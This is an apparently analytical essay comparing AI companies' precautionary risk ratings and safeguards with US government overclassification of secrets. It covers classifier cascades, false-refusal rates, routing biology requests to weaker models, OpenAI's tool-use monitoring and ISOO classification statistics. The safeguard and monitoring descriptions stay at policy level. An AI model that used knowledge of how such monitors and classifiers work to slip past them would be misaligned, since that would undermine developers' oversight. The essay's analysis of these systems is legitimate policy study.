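| Safeguard | Extra computing | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38% more harmless requests refused |
| Anthropic's next generation, January 2026 | about 1% | 0.05% of harmless requests refused |
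| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | – | a weaker model steps in during fewer than 5% of sessions |
| Fable 5 after an update, August 2026 | – | about 85% fewer biology requests go to a weaker model |
| OpenAI's internal monitoring, August 2026 | about 20% of the computing monitored | – |

The figures for the first two rows come from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The first classifiers wrongly refused about one harmless request in 260, and the next generation about one in 2,000. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A detector that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange. It passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. Because the detector doesn't refuse anything itself, it can be oversensitive without bothering many users. The researchers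 all worked at Anthropic and had a reason to want cheaper safeguards. They write that the old system's costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the classifiers.

These savings came from better engineering, while the safeguards still had a narrow target, essentially questions about weapons. When Anthropic released the more capable Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it was "no longer certain" that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and also tuned its safeguards against hacking cautiously. More than 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, so the average user would hardly notice the change, but a biologist would. The blocked topics included ordinary laboratory methods and molecular mechanisms, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*.

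Anthropic had chosen to accept these false alarms. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that better-targeted safeguards would have taken weeks or months longer, and that the company preferred to let everyone else use the model in the meantime. The August update let through many more questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Some of those blocked requests would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so neither the 5% nor the 85% measures how many false alarms there were.

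OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that the company's new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the inference it monitored. (Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its parameters.) That isn't 20% of everything OpenAI spends on computing. The company has not disclosed what share of its computing it monitors, and a spokesperson said that it would not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

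Astra's rating caused only part of the expense. OpenAI requires the monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model with tools, such as a web browser, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. On August 7, the possible Critical rating extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools within the company. When OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September, it extended similar monitoring to all customers' use of the model with tools, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost".

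Two days before the release, OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. Users of OpenAI's own apps might be able to review a paused action and continue, but for businesses that connect their software directly to the model, the task would stop. The company expected "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* points out that the limits also keep some agencies and businesses from using Astra to find holes in their own defenses. In that case a false alarm harms security, because it blocks work that would have made somebody safer.

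It is harder to tell how much delay the rating caused. Astra came out four weeks after OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, but during those weeks the company was also rebuilding its research systems because of the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in had also led it to pause reinforcement learning (a stage of training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI describes "great cost and delays" to its research but does not say how much of either came from the break-in and how much from the rating.

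Competition makes any delay more harmful to a company. In February 2025, senior safety staff at Anthropic told its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that without the right safeguards Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help someone create bioweapons. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the model was days from release and the company was rushing to keep up with its rivals. Doubts are likely to arise just before launch because that is when the final tests happen.

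A company under this pressure can loosen what a rating requires without lowering the rating. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave competition as a reason, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

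### Does paying for caution prevent inflation?

Under the cost rule for choosing a tier, if a miss does society 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, a High rating is worthwhile above a 2% chance of danger. But people who assign ratings respond to the harm they bear themselves. Suppose an official bears a hundredth of the harm from a false alarm and a tenth of the harm from a miss. Measured in false alarms, those shares are 0.01 and 5, so the official will choose the higher tier above a chance of 0.01 / 5.01, or 0.2%. Suppose an AI company bears all the harm from a false alarm and a fifth of the harm from a miss. Its shares are 1 and 10, so it will choose the higher tier only above 1 / 11, or 9%.

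With these invented numbers, the official overclassifies and the company gives too few High ratings. The company will give too few whenever it bears a larger share of the harm from false alarms than from misses. That seems likely for the worst disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns, however many people are killed. It is less clear for smaller incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI itself suffered much of the harm. No company bears all the harm from a false alarm, because some of it falls on people like the biologists who can't use Fable 5.

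A good reply to this argument is that a developer pays for much of its protection only once. Anthropic doesn't need a new bounty program or a new contract for monitoring black markets every time it releases a model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* shows that classifiers for hacking and biology also run on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. OpenAI has strengthened its protections against hacking with each launch since February 2026, when it first treated a model as High in that area, and it built Astra's safeguards on those of GPT-5.6 Sol. For the next model, a High rating may add little cost beyond running existing classifiers and doing another round of testing.

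Suppose this cuts the cost of a false alarm to a tenth. The company in the example will now rate a model High if its chance of being dangerous is above 1%, rather than 9%. A model with a 3% chance would have been rated Low if it had come first, but it is rated High because the company has already paid for the safeguards for an earlier model. If the company releases a series of such models, its share of High ratings will rise without any rise in risk. This tier inflation can happen even if the company's safety staff have not become more fearful.

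But this kind of inflation may be worthwhile. If safeguards have become less burdensome for everyone, society's own threshold for a High rating also falls, from 2% to 0.2%, and the additional High ratings are justified. Overclassification is different because a false alarm places little burden on the official but still harms the agencies that never see the document and the public that can't debate it. Whether inflation in AI ratings is worthwhile therefore depends on whether the total burden of the safeguards has fallen or has only moved from the company to its users. Anthropic's second generation of classifiers did reduce the total burden, since refusals and computing both fell. Blocking nearly all of biology saved the company weeks or months but shifted the burden to biologists.

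The reply also works only while the old safeguards are good enough, and Fable 5 and Astra both needed new ones. If the argument is right, developers should be most reluctant to rate the first model that might belong in a tier, and more willing to give later models the same rating. The reluctance should return at the next tier up, where the safeguards don't exist yet. OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as possibly Critical before it had confirmed the rating doesn't fit this prediction very well, although the company had just seen the consequences of a miss.

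### Are alarming ratings marketing?

A more cynical explanation for high ratings is that they help to sell AI models. Saying that a model is dangerous is close to saying that it is extremely good, and the same experiment can support both claims. In its launch announcement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer restrictions, Anthropic describes a test in which the model did better than specialized biology software at predicting how genetic changes would affect a virus's outer shell. The company presents the result as both a promising sign for gene therapy and a reason for concern about dangerous viruses. Likewise, OpenAI introduced Astra as its most capable widely available model and, in the next sentence, as its first to reach the Critical level for hacking.

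Critics also suspect that warnings serve companies' financial interests. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for AI laboratories to slow down or pause in June 2026, days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. A slowdown could suit a company already near the front, and strict rules could burden smaller rivals that can't afford the testing. The timing is at most weak evidence of a financial motive, because a company that sincerely feared its products would also have published a warning at some point, and Anthropic had been publishing warnings for years before the reported filing.

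The best answer to the charge is that companies attach expensive safeguards to the ratings. A company that wanted only publicity could boast about its test results and release the model without restrictions. Anthropic instead made its best public model nearly useless for professional work in biology, the field where it sees the greatest potential for AI to do good. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that customers had already complained about needless blocking by the company's earlier filters, and that the company conceded Fable 5 would block some harmless requests at first. Amodei has also asked for rules that would bind his own company. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wants mandatory tests for dangerous abilities and government power to block dangerous AI.

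This answer is fairly strong against the claim that the ratings are empty talk. It is weaker against the claim that they are good business, because expensive restraint can impress governments and large customers, and an established company may gain from mandatory testing even if it must take the tests too. The answer also weakens as safeguards get cheaper, because a company's willingness to give another High rating is little evidence of what it believes if the rating costs it almost nothing.

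Motives may not matter much if outsiders can check the ratings, since a company can have a financial motive to exaggerate and still be right about the danger. Outsiders can, in principle, check some of the evidence. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra discovered two previously unknown security flaws during testing, and the affected software's maintainers can confirm whether the flaws are real.

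The safeguards can get in the way of such checks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to a weaker model. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic insisted on keeping all prompts for 30 days. In this respect, an alarming rating works somewhat like a secrecy stamp. Anthropic did let outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, attack the safeguards, but this tests how well the company contains the model's abilities, not whether those abilities are as dangerous as the company believes.

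Publicity also explains the first model in a tier better than the tenth. OpenAI's first Critical rating was news because no model had received one before. If publicity were the main motive, companies should lose interest in a tier once it has many models, whereas cheap, reusable safeguards would lead them to keep adding more.

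## What happened when the US changed its rule for doubtful secrets

Officials' reasons for classifying too much have changed little since the 1950s, but presidents have changed the rule for doubtful cases four times since 1982. If that rule strongly affects how much officials classify, the number of new secrets should have risen after Ronald Reagan told them to lean toward secrecy, fallen after Bill Clinton told them the opposite, risen after George W. Bush dropped Clinton's rule, and fallen after Barack Obama restored it. ISOO's yearly counts of classification decisions fit this prediction well for only one of the four changes, and the counts are so flawed that even that match is weak evidence.

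### The four rules

Jimmy Carter's 1978 order favored the less restrictive choice when officials were in doubt. Reagan's Executive Order 12356, which took effect in August 1982, favored the more restrictive one. If officials had "reasonable doubt" about whether information needed to be secret, they had to safeguard it "as if it were classified" until someone with original classification authority decided. If they were unsure about the level, they had to use the higher one in the meantime. In both cases, the authorized official had 30 days to decide (University of Oregon, *Executive Order 12356 (47 FR 14874)*). In an earlier version of Kosar's study for the Congressional Research Service, Harold Relyea (2005) reports that critics accused Reagan of reversing a 30-year trend toward narrower secrecy.

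The deadline makes Reagan's rule milder than it first looks. Suppose a military analyst with no classification authority writes a report on a foreign harbor and can't tell whether it should be secret. The analyst locks the report away and sends it to an authorized official, who has a month to classify it or lift the protection. The rule doesn't cover what the official should do if the doubt remains after that month, although Relyea reads the order as an instruction to err on the side of secrecy. An AI company that gives a model a precautionary rating also protects first and investigates later, but it has no comparable deadline for settling the rating.

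Clinton's order took effect in October 1995. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 12958* (1995), if there was "significant doubt" about the need to classify information, "it shall not be classified". If the doubt was about the level of classification, officials had to choose the lower one. Unlike Reagan's rule, this one applied to the final decision, and it required more doubt. Clinton never explained what made a doubt "significant", as Relyea points out. An official with only mild doubts could classify a document under either president. Outsiders couldn't enforce the rule, because Clinton specified that it created no rights a court could review.

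Bush's *Executive Order 13292* (White House, March 2003) removed both of Clinton's presumptions without replacing them. Officials in doubt had only the general test of expected damage. Under both presidents, an employee without classification authority who thought new information should be secret had to protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which had 30 days to decide.

Obama's Order 13526, which he signed in December 2009, restored the presumptions against classifying and against the higher level. It took effect in mid-2010.

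None of these rules directly governed derivative classification, which only carries over existing markings. In 2016, fewer than one in 1,000 classification decisions were original rather than derivative. A doubt rule for secrets therefore directly affects a much smaller share of decisions than an AI company's doubt rule, which can affect every new model the company tests.

### ISOO's counts

Original decisions are still the best place to look for an effect, because they require an official to judge whether information should be secret. The table compares them with derivative decisions. US fiscal years run from October to September, so fiscal 1996 was the first under Clinton's order.

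The figures from 1998 on come from ISOO's *2017 Report to the President*, which includes later corrections. Most of the earlier figures come from ISOO's report for that year. The entries for 1980 to 1983 are rough calculations from a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1984), which gives only the size of the change in 1983. The 1991 entries are calculated from percentage changes that ISOO published a year later. The table has no entries for 1984 and 1985.

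| Fiscal year | Rule in doubtful cases favors | Original decisions | Derivative decisions (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–82 | less secrecy | at least about 1.1 million a year | – |
| 1983 | more secrecy | about 0.9 million | – |
| 1986 | more secrecy | 1,221,110 | 9.5 |
| 1987 | more secrecy | 2,030,770 | 9.8 |
| 1988 | more secrecy | 2,508,693 | 7.9 |
| 1989 | more secrecy | 501,794 | 6.3 |
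| 1990 | more secrecy | 490,975 | 6.3 |
| 1991 | more secrecy | about 511,000 | about 6.6 |
| 1992 | more secrecy | 480,843 | 5.9 |
| 1993 | more secrecy | 245,951 | 6.2 |
| 1994 | more secrecy | 204,683 | 4.6 |
| 1995 | more secrecy | 167,840 | 3.4 |
| 1996 | less secrecy | 105,163 | 5.7 |
| 1997 | less secrecy | 158,788 | 6.4 |
| 1998 | less secrecy | 137,005 | 7.2 |
| 1999 | less secrecy | 169,735 | 7.9 |
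| 2000 | less secrecy | 221,069 | 22.7 |
| 2001 | less secrecy | 260,678 | 20.9 (at first 32.8) |
| 2002 | less secrecy | 217,288 | 23.5 |
| 2003 | less secrecy, then no rule | 234,052 | 14.0 |
| 2004 | no rule | 351,150 | 15.3 |
| 2005 | no rule | 258,633 | 13.9 |
| 2006 | no rule | 231,996 | 20.3 |
| 2007 | no rule | 233,639 | 22.9 |
| 2008 | no rule | 203,541 | 23.2 |
| 2009 | no rule | 183,224 | 54.7 |
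| 2010 | no rule, then less secrecy | 224,734 | 76.6 |
| 2011 | less secrecy | 127,072 | 92.1 |
| 2012 | less secrecy | 73,477 | 95.2 |
| 2013 | less secrecy | 58,794 | 80.1 |
| 2014 | less secrecy | 46,800 | 77.5 |
| 2015 | less secrecy | 53,425 | 52.8 |
| 2016 | less secrecy | 39,240 | 55.2 |
| 2017 | less secrecy | 58,501 | 49.4 |

The largest drop in original decisions came mostly from correcting a counting error. ISOO's *FY 1988 Report to the President* gives 2.5 million original decisions, and a year later the count was 0.5 million. In its *1989 Report to the President* (1990), ISOO declined to take credit for the drop and attributed it mainly to better counting by the Navy. Large agencies estimated their totals by counting a sample of decisions and scaling it up. Several Navy offices had been reporting every classified document they held instead of only their own new decisions, and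 the Navy had then multiplied their figures to cover offices that reported nothing. In 1987 and 1988, the Navy's total exceeded that of all other classifiers combined.

The timing of the Defense Department's samples also made the 1987 figures less reliable. According to ISOO's *1987 Report to the President* (1988), the department counted its decisions in two separate weeks and multiplied the sum by 26. In 1987 both weeks happened to coincide with heavy naval activity related to operations in the Persian Gulf. With this method, 1,000 extra decisions in a sampled week add 26,000 to the annual total, while extra decisions in other weeks add nothing. Original decisions across the government appeared to rise by 66% that year, although the agencies outside the Defense Department reported 9% fewer.

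Agencies also disagreed about what to count. In the late 1980s the State Department treated all its decisions as original, including those that other agencies would have called derivative. When the Navy trained its staff to count properly, 35% of its original classifiers realized they could do all their work through derivative classification, and the Navy cut 163 people from its list of original classifiers. Relabeling decisions as derivative in this way reduces the number of original decisions without making anything public.

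The lower level persisted after the correction. ISOO's *1990 annual report* shows a further drop of only 2%, so comparisons starting in 1989 are more reliable than those starting earlier.

### Did the number of new secrets follow the rule?

In the first year under Reagan's order, officials made almost 200,000 fewer original classification decisions than in any of the previous three years, a drop of 18%. Most of the reduction was in Secret and Top Secret decisions. Reagan had told officials to lean toward classifying and toward the higher level, so both changes go against the prediction. But the counts from the early 1980s are too poor to show that his rule had no effect.

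The number of original classification decisions began falling years before Clinton's rule. It dropped by about two thirds between 1992 and 1995, while Reagan's order was still in force. ISOO's *1994 Report to the President* (1995) attributed the decline to the end of the Cold War and cuts in the size of the government. The Defense Department reported 47% fewer original decisions in 1994.

Officials may have started to follow the new rule before it took effect. Clinton ordered a review of secrecy soon after taking office in 1993, and by March 1994, when ISOO's *1993 Report to the President* (1994) came out, the new system was in the final stages of preparation. But the end of the Cold War led to both the review and the decline in military secrets, so we can't tell from the timing how much of the decline came from officials anticipating the rule.

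The first year under Clinton's order fits the prediction better. Original decisions fell by 37%, from 167,840 in ISOO's *Fiscal Year 1995 Report to the President* to 105,163 in its *Fiscal Year 1996 Report to the President*. But the order also required agency heads to delegate classification authority again, and the number of officials who held it fell by 959, to 4,420. Some of the decline in decisions may have come from having fewer officials who could make them, rather than from the new rule for doubtful cases.

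The decline ended in 1997, when original decisions rose by 51%. By 2001 there were two and a half times as many as in 1996, although the rule had stayed the same. The attacks of September 11 can explain very little of this rise because fiscal 2001 ended 19 days later. In its *FY 1997 Report to the President*, ISOO said the early part of the rise seemed to come from changes in counting methods. It also worried that agencies with shrinking staffs were concentrating on declassification and paying less attention to their standards for classifying.

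After Bush removed the rule in 2003, classification at first rose as predicted. Original decisions increased by 8% that year and by 50% the next, to 351,150, the most since 1992. But the United States invaded Iraq in the same month that Bush changed the order. ISOO's *2002 Report to the President* had already linked a rise in classification to the war on terrorism and said such increases were to be expected in a crisis. The number of decisions then fell by 26% in 2005. By 2009 it was lower than in 2002, the last full year under Clinton's rule, even though officials still had no instruction to avoid classifying when in doubt.

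The best evidence that a doubt rule matters comes from Obama's order. Original classification decisions fell by 83% between 2010 and 2016, from 224,734 to 39,240. The figures for these years are probably more reliable than the early ones, since ISOO considered its data on original decisions "more closely tracked and more exact" than its data on derivative ones.

Here too, other changes could have produced much of the fall. The number of officials with original classification authority had already dropped from 4,109 in 2008 to 2,557 in 2009, before Obama signed the order. Agencies also overhauled their classification guides in 2012 and 2017. A guide lists which facts about a subject are secret and at what level. Once a guide covers a subject, staff can use it to mark new documents, which counts as a derivative decision rather than an original one. Between 2010 and 2012, the annual number of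 original decisions fell by about 151,000, while derivative decisions rose by almost 19 million. Even if all 151,000 had become derivative decisions, the shift would have been too small to notice in the derivative total.

A modest effect would be hard to detect in any of these periods. Between 1996 and 2002 the doubt rule didn't change, yet the number of original decisions rose or fell by an average of 26% a year. That variation would hide the effect of a rule that made officials 10% or 15% less likely to classify. The numbers grew for five years under Clinton's rule against classifying in cases of doubt, so such a rule can't by itself stop growth, though it may still have some effect.

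### Did officials choose lower levels?

Each rule also covered doubt about the level of classification, and ISOO's breakdown by level allows a separate test of that part. If officials followed Clinton's instruction to choose the lower level when in doubt, the share of original decisions at Confidential, the lowest level, should have grown. The share was 49% in 1989, under Reagan's rule, and 30% in 1998, 49% in 2000 and 36% in 2001, under Clinton's. These figures show no clear change in either direction.

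The next two changes fit better, at least at first. After Bush dropped the instruction, the Confidential share fell from 42% in 2002 to 17% in 2008. After Obama restored it, the share rose from 18% in 2010 to 33% in 2012. But Top Secret decisions also rose, from 2% of the total in 2010 to 15% in 2011, when the rule should have reduced them. By 2017 the Confidential share had fallen back to 15%.

ISOO suggested that one reason for the decline of the Confidential level was that agencies had in effect only two sets of security clearances, storage requirements and computer protections for the three levels. Choosing Confidential over Secret therefore saved little trouble. A rule that favors the lower level probably has more effect when that level's requirements are noticeably easier to meet.

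### The apparent explosion in derivative secrets

The annual count of derivative decisions rose from 3.4 million in 1995 to 95.2 million in 2012, but much of the increase came in two jumps. The count nearly tripled in 2000, and it more than doubled in 2009, when agencies began to include email. If an official who used to write one classified memo about a project now sends 30 short emails about it, the count goes from 1 to 30, even though no new fact has been kept from the public. Original decisions fell by 10% in 2009, as the National Coalition for History noted.

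Later corrections also changed the derivative figures substantially. ISOO's *Report to the President* for fiscal 2001 gives 32.8 million derivative decisions, but the office's 2017 table gives 20.9 million for the same year. Derivative decisions fell by 28% in 2002 if measured from the first figure, but rose by 12% if measured from the second. The counts of original decisions changed much less. The count for 2000, for example, was 220,926 in ISOO's *Report to the President* for that year and 221,069 in the 2017 table.

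Even whether secrecy grew or shrank after 2001 depends on which version of the figures one uses. *ISOO Reports Nine Percent Drop in Classification* (Aftergood, 2006) described the 15.6 million decisions of 2004 as a record and quoted ISOO's director, William Leonard, on "three years of rising numbers". The 2017 table instead has more than 20 million decisions in each year from 2000 to 2002, followed by a drop of about 40% in 2003.

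ISOO said in its *Report to the President* for fiscal 2016 that agencies estimated their derivative decisions from samples, and it called the data "problematic". It kept publishing them partly because they showed where in the government classified material was accumulating. The State Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, separately found that department's figures unreliable.

Derivative classification decisions fell by almost half between 2012 and 2017, without any new rule for doubtful secrets. Anyone who treats the rise to 2012 as proof of growing secrecy would also have to explain that fall. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, had already observed from the 2012 figures that parts of the system were shrinking by some standards (*Executive Office Reports that Classification Is Declining*).

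Even perfect counts would lack most of the information needed to test for inflation. In ISOO's *2018 Report to the President*, its director, Mark Bradley, wrote that the government was producing petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of classified and other sensitive data every month. If officials write ten times as many messages and classify the same share of them, the number of decisions grows tenfold even though their standards haven't changed. To detect inflation, researchers would need to know how many documents officials wrote each year and how many of those deserved protection, but ISOO's series contains neither number.

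### How much is overclassified?

Well-placed officials' estimates of overclassification range from 50% to 90%. Carol Haave, a deputy under secretary of defense, told a House subcommittee in 2004 that about half of classification decisions went too far, and Leonard put the share above half. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, thought three quarters of the classified material he had read for the inquiry should not have been secret. Rodney McDaniel, the Reagan official who blamed overclassification on agencies protecting their turf, gave the highest estimate. He thought only about 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets.

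Averaging these figures would be a mistake. They are experienced people's impressions of whatever they happened to read, not the result of checking a random sample of documents against the official criteria. Kean's commission, for example, read files about past failures, which agencies had more reason than usual to hide and which may have become less sensitive. The estimates also cover different complaints. One official may mean that a document should be public, and another that a document marked Top Secret should only be Secret.

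Inspections counted actual errors, but mostly errors other than overclassification. ISOO's *FY 1992 Report to the President* describes a review of 10,933 documents that found 2,878 discrepancies, an error rate of 26%. When agencies inspected themselves in 1994, they reported only 555 cases of overclassification, in a year with 4.8 million classification decisions. That low count reflects how the inspections were done more than how often documents were overclassified, because the inspectors worked for the agencies that had classified them.

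Formal challenges by people with clearances give a low estimate too. Agencies changed the marking at least partly in 17.5% of the cases brought in 2016 and in 8% of those brought in 2017. But there are fewer than a thousand challenges a year, and most come from the Defense Department, so these cases are far from a representative sample.

Requests for declassification give a much higher figure. From 1996 to 2017, agencies asked to review particular records released an average of 64% in full and another 27% in part. Requesters could appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. According to Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019), that panel upheld the agency's decision in full only 7% of the time. But people request records they have some hope of getting, and secrets lose their sensitivity with age. A survey of a harbor's defenses may deserve to be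 Secret in 1985 and be harmless in 2010. A high release rate shows that many documents stay secret longer than they need to, but not that officials were wrong to classify them.

The evidence that the government keeps too much secret is nonetheless strong, because so many people with different interests agree that it does. They include Defense Department commissions, the lawyer who defended the government's secrecy in the Pentagon Papers case, and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system. In 2018 ISOO called overclassification the most common form of inaccurate classification and wrote that nearly all users of the system thought misclassification undermined it to some degree. Nobody knows whether the overclassified share is closer to a fifth of all secrets or four fifths.

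The evidence that overclassification keeps growing is much weaker, because nobody has measured it by the same method at two different dates. A Defense Department committee complained of too much secrecy in 1956, as did another commission in 1985 and Haave in 2004. They would have made the same complaints if half of all secrets had been unnecessary in each of those years.

Overclassification could become a bigger problem even if the proportion of needless secrets stayed constant. If half of all classified documents don't need to be secret and officials produce ten times as many documents, there are ten times as many needless secrets to store, guard and eventually review. Critics who say that overclassification is getting worse may be right in this sense. But a reader could still infer as much from a Secret stamp as before, because the share of needless secrets would not have changed.

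### The end of the counts

ISOO last published the number of classification decisions for fiscal 2017. Its next report, in August 2019, omitted that number. Bradley said he had changed the format after his staff analyzed the data agencies had supplied. He had concluded that ISOO needed uniform, accurate methods that reflected how agencies worked with electronic records, and he expected the reform to take several years. The report still gave the number of officials with original classification authority, which had fallen again, from 1,867 to 1,674.

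The decision removed bad data, but it also removed the counts of original decisions, which were a small part of the total and which ISOO had considered more exact. Unredacted regretted the loss of these counts and of the figures for costs and formal challenges. It also wrote that original decisions had been increasing even as fewer officials had the authority to make them. The last entries in the table are weak evidence for that increase, because they show a fall of 27% in 2016 followed by a rise of 49% in 2017. ISOO mistakenly called the 2017 rise the first in four years, although its own table shows a rise of 14% in 2015.

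Obama's order therefore has the longest run of reasonably consistent figures for original decisions after a change in the doubt rule. But those figures stop after seven full fiscal years, when the decline may have been reversing. ISOO wrote in 2018 that it couldn't yet tell whether the latest changes were anomalies or new trends. The figures can't show which they were, or whether officials have classified more or less in the nine fiscal years since they stopped.

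## How labels are copied and why they seldom come off

The presidents' rules for doubtful cases directly affected only original classification decisions, which were a tiny fraction of all classification decisions. Other rules determine how far a marking spreads and how long it lasts. These rules can fill a tier with needless labels even if every original decision was right.

### One secret, thousands of documents

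Suppose again that an official classifies the range of a new radar as Secret and lists the range in the project's classification guide. Every later budget memo, test report and email that mentions the range must carry the marking. Even if the manufacturer prints the range in a sales brochure six years later, staff must keep marking it Secret until someone with authority changes the guide.

Anyone with access to classified information may have to copy markings in this way. Goitein and Shapiro counted more than 2.4 million such people in 2011. Those who think a marking is out of date can challenge it, but few do.

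Some guides are so broad that applying them takes judgment, when it should be fairly mechanical. Goitein and Shapiro quote State Department criteria for disputes in which the United States has acted as an intermediary. Staff were to classify information if its release might "inflame emotions, or otherwise prejudice U.S. interests". That could cover almost any frank remark about a foreign leader. Someone who applies that criterion to a new fact is in effect making an original decision, though the statistics count it as derivative.

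Guides also go out of date. According to the National Coalition for History, 67% of the guides in use in fiscal 2008 had gone more than five years without an update, although the executive order required one at least every five years. That figure predates the overhauls of 2012 and 2017, so guides may have been more up to date since. Officials keep using an old guide to mark new documents Secret whether or not it is still right. It may be, since the design of a submarine can stay sensitive for decades.

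Fewer original decisions should lead to fewer copies, since every copy goes back to an original decision. The Project On Government Oversight made this argument about fiscal 2012, when original decisions had fallen sharply but derivative ones had reached a record. The argument is sound, but the effect can be very slow, because writers copy from old secrets as well as new ones. Suppose officials create 100 secrets a year, each secret lasts 25 years, and staff repeat each one in 100 documents a year. At any time, 2,500 secrets are in force, and staff mark 250,000 documents a year. If officials halve the number of new secrets, 2,450 are in force a year later and staff mark 245,000 documents, a drop of only 2%. Derivative decisions fell by almost half between 2012 and 2017, which is too fast to be the result of fewer original decisions unless staff mostly copy very recent secrets.

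### How a secret is supposed to expire

An official who makes an original decision must also choose a date or event that ends the secrecy. The limit is normally ten years, or 25 if the information is sensitive enough. Only things like the identities of human sources and key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction can be given a longer limit. Officials chose ten years or less in 58% of original decisions in fiscal 2008 and in 74% in fiscal 2010, then a record.

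Officially, a label lapses when its declassification date arrives. Goitein and Shapiro call this "automatic" declassification a misnomer, and the history of the 25-year limit shows why. In 1995, Bill Clinton ordered agencies to declassify most records more than 25 years old within five years, "whether or not the records have been reviewed". Records would become public unless an agency acted to keep them secret, which reversed the usual burden. This was also the only method cheap enough for hundreds of millions of pages.

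Many agencies were unwilling to release pages that nobody had read. In 1998, Congress passed the Kyl-Lott Amendment, which requires a page-by-page search of each document for information about atomic weapons or nuclear material unless the document is "highly unlikely" to contain any. This doubt rule for removing labels favors secrecy. An agency that is only fairly sure a box of old shipping records holds no nuclear secrets still has to read every page.

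Records may also have to be referred to other agencies, because in general only the agency that created a piece of classified information may declassify it. If a State Department cable from 1975 quotes a CIA report and a Navy estimate, all three have to review it, and the public has to wait for the slowest. In fiscal 2008, an estimated 51 million pages containing several agencies' information needed review by the end of 2009, and the government's oversight office was not confident that agencies would finish in time.

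Clinton's deadline passed, and later orders extended it repeatedly. In 2011, the National Archives still had a backlog of more than 400 million pages. Barack Obama had told agencies to clear it by the end of 2013, with a new National Declassification Center coordinating the referrals. Clearing it in four years would have meant reviewing about 100 million pages a year. Agencies declassified 31 million pages in fiscal 2008, though they must have reviewed more. At one minute a page, reading 400 million pages once would take about 3,300 years of full-time work.

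An agency also saves little money by declassifying documents sooner. Goitein and Shapiro cite a 1993 government study in which an ordinary five-drawer filing cabinet cost $174 and one for classified papers cost $2,160. A cabinet might hold 10,000 pages, which would take a reader about four weeks to check at a minute a page. Paying the reader would probably cost more than the secure cabinet. Removing a label is therefore rarely worthwhile for the agency, even if the public would benefit from reading the document.

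### What happens when somebody asks

Documents are much more likely to be declassified, at least in part, when someone asks for them specifically. When members of the public requested reviews of particular records between fiscal 1996 and 2010, only 8% of the pages stayed classified in full. But requesters favor records they have some hope of getting, and they must describe a document well enough for the agency to find it, so they rarely ask for papers whose existence is itself a secret. The sample is also tiny, since agencies processed an average of only about 4,400 requests a year.

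Pages that stay classified after a first review are harder to get released. In fiscal 2008, agencies kept 58% of appealed pages fully classified, compared with 8% of pages in first reviews. But in fiscal 2010, they released 61% of appealed pages at least in part, so a page's release evidently depends on whether someone appeals as well as on what the page contains. Requesters can also sue under the Freedom of Information Act, but courts almost never overturn an agency's decision to classify.

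A secrecy label can last for years if nobody questions it. The Navy classified a report titled "Shark Attacks on Human Beings" around the time of the Second World War, although most of the 69 attacks it described had happened before 1941 and it reprinted a museum magazine's article from 1916. The report stayed secret until a House subcommittee asked about it in 1958. A label can also return after it has been removed. In 2004, the Defense Intelligence Agency blacked out parts of a profile of the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet that the government had already declassified, including the details that he drank scotch and liked parties.

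### How old labels inflate a tier

Slow removal can cause tier inflation without any change in how officials classify. Suppose officials create 100 secrets a year, all of them justified, and each stops being sensitive after 10 years. If every label lasts 25 years, 2,500 secrets will eventually be labeled, but only 1,000 will still need protection. The share of needless labels will have risen from zero to 60%. If a review backlog keeps labels on for 40 years, that share will reach 75%. It stops rising once labels come off as fast as officials add them.

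This may explain some of the very high estimates of overclassification. Senator John Kerry's committee read thousands of classified pages while investigating the fate of missing American soldiers. In 1993, he thought that at most a couple of hundred of those pages still had any "current" importance. Many of them may have been rightly classified when they were written. The best remedy in such cases is an expiry date that works, and a stricter test for new secrets would do little to help.

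### What a new AI model inherits

A memo about the radar repeats a fact from the guide, but a new AI model differs from its predecessor, so its developer has to decide how much of the old finding still applies. The frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI let the company skip some of the work if a new version is not much more capable than the last one.

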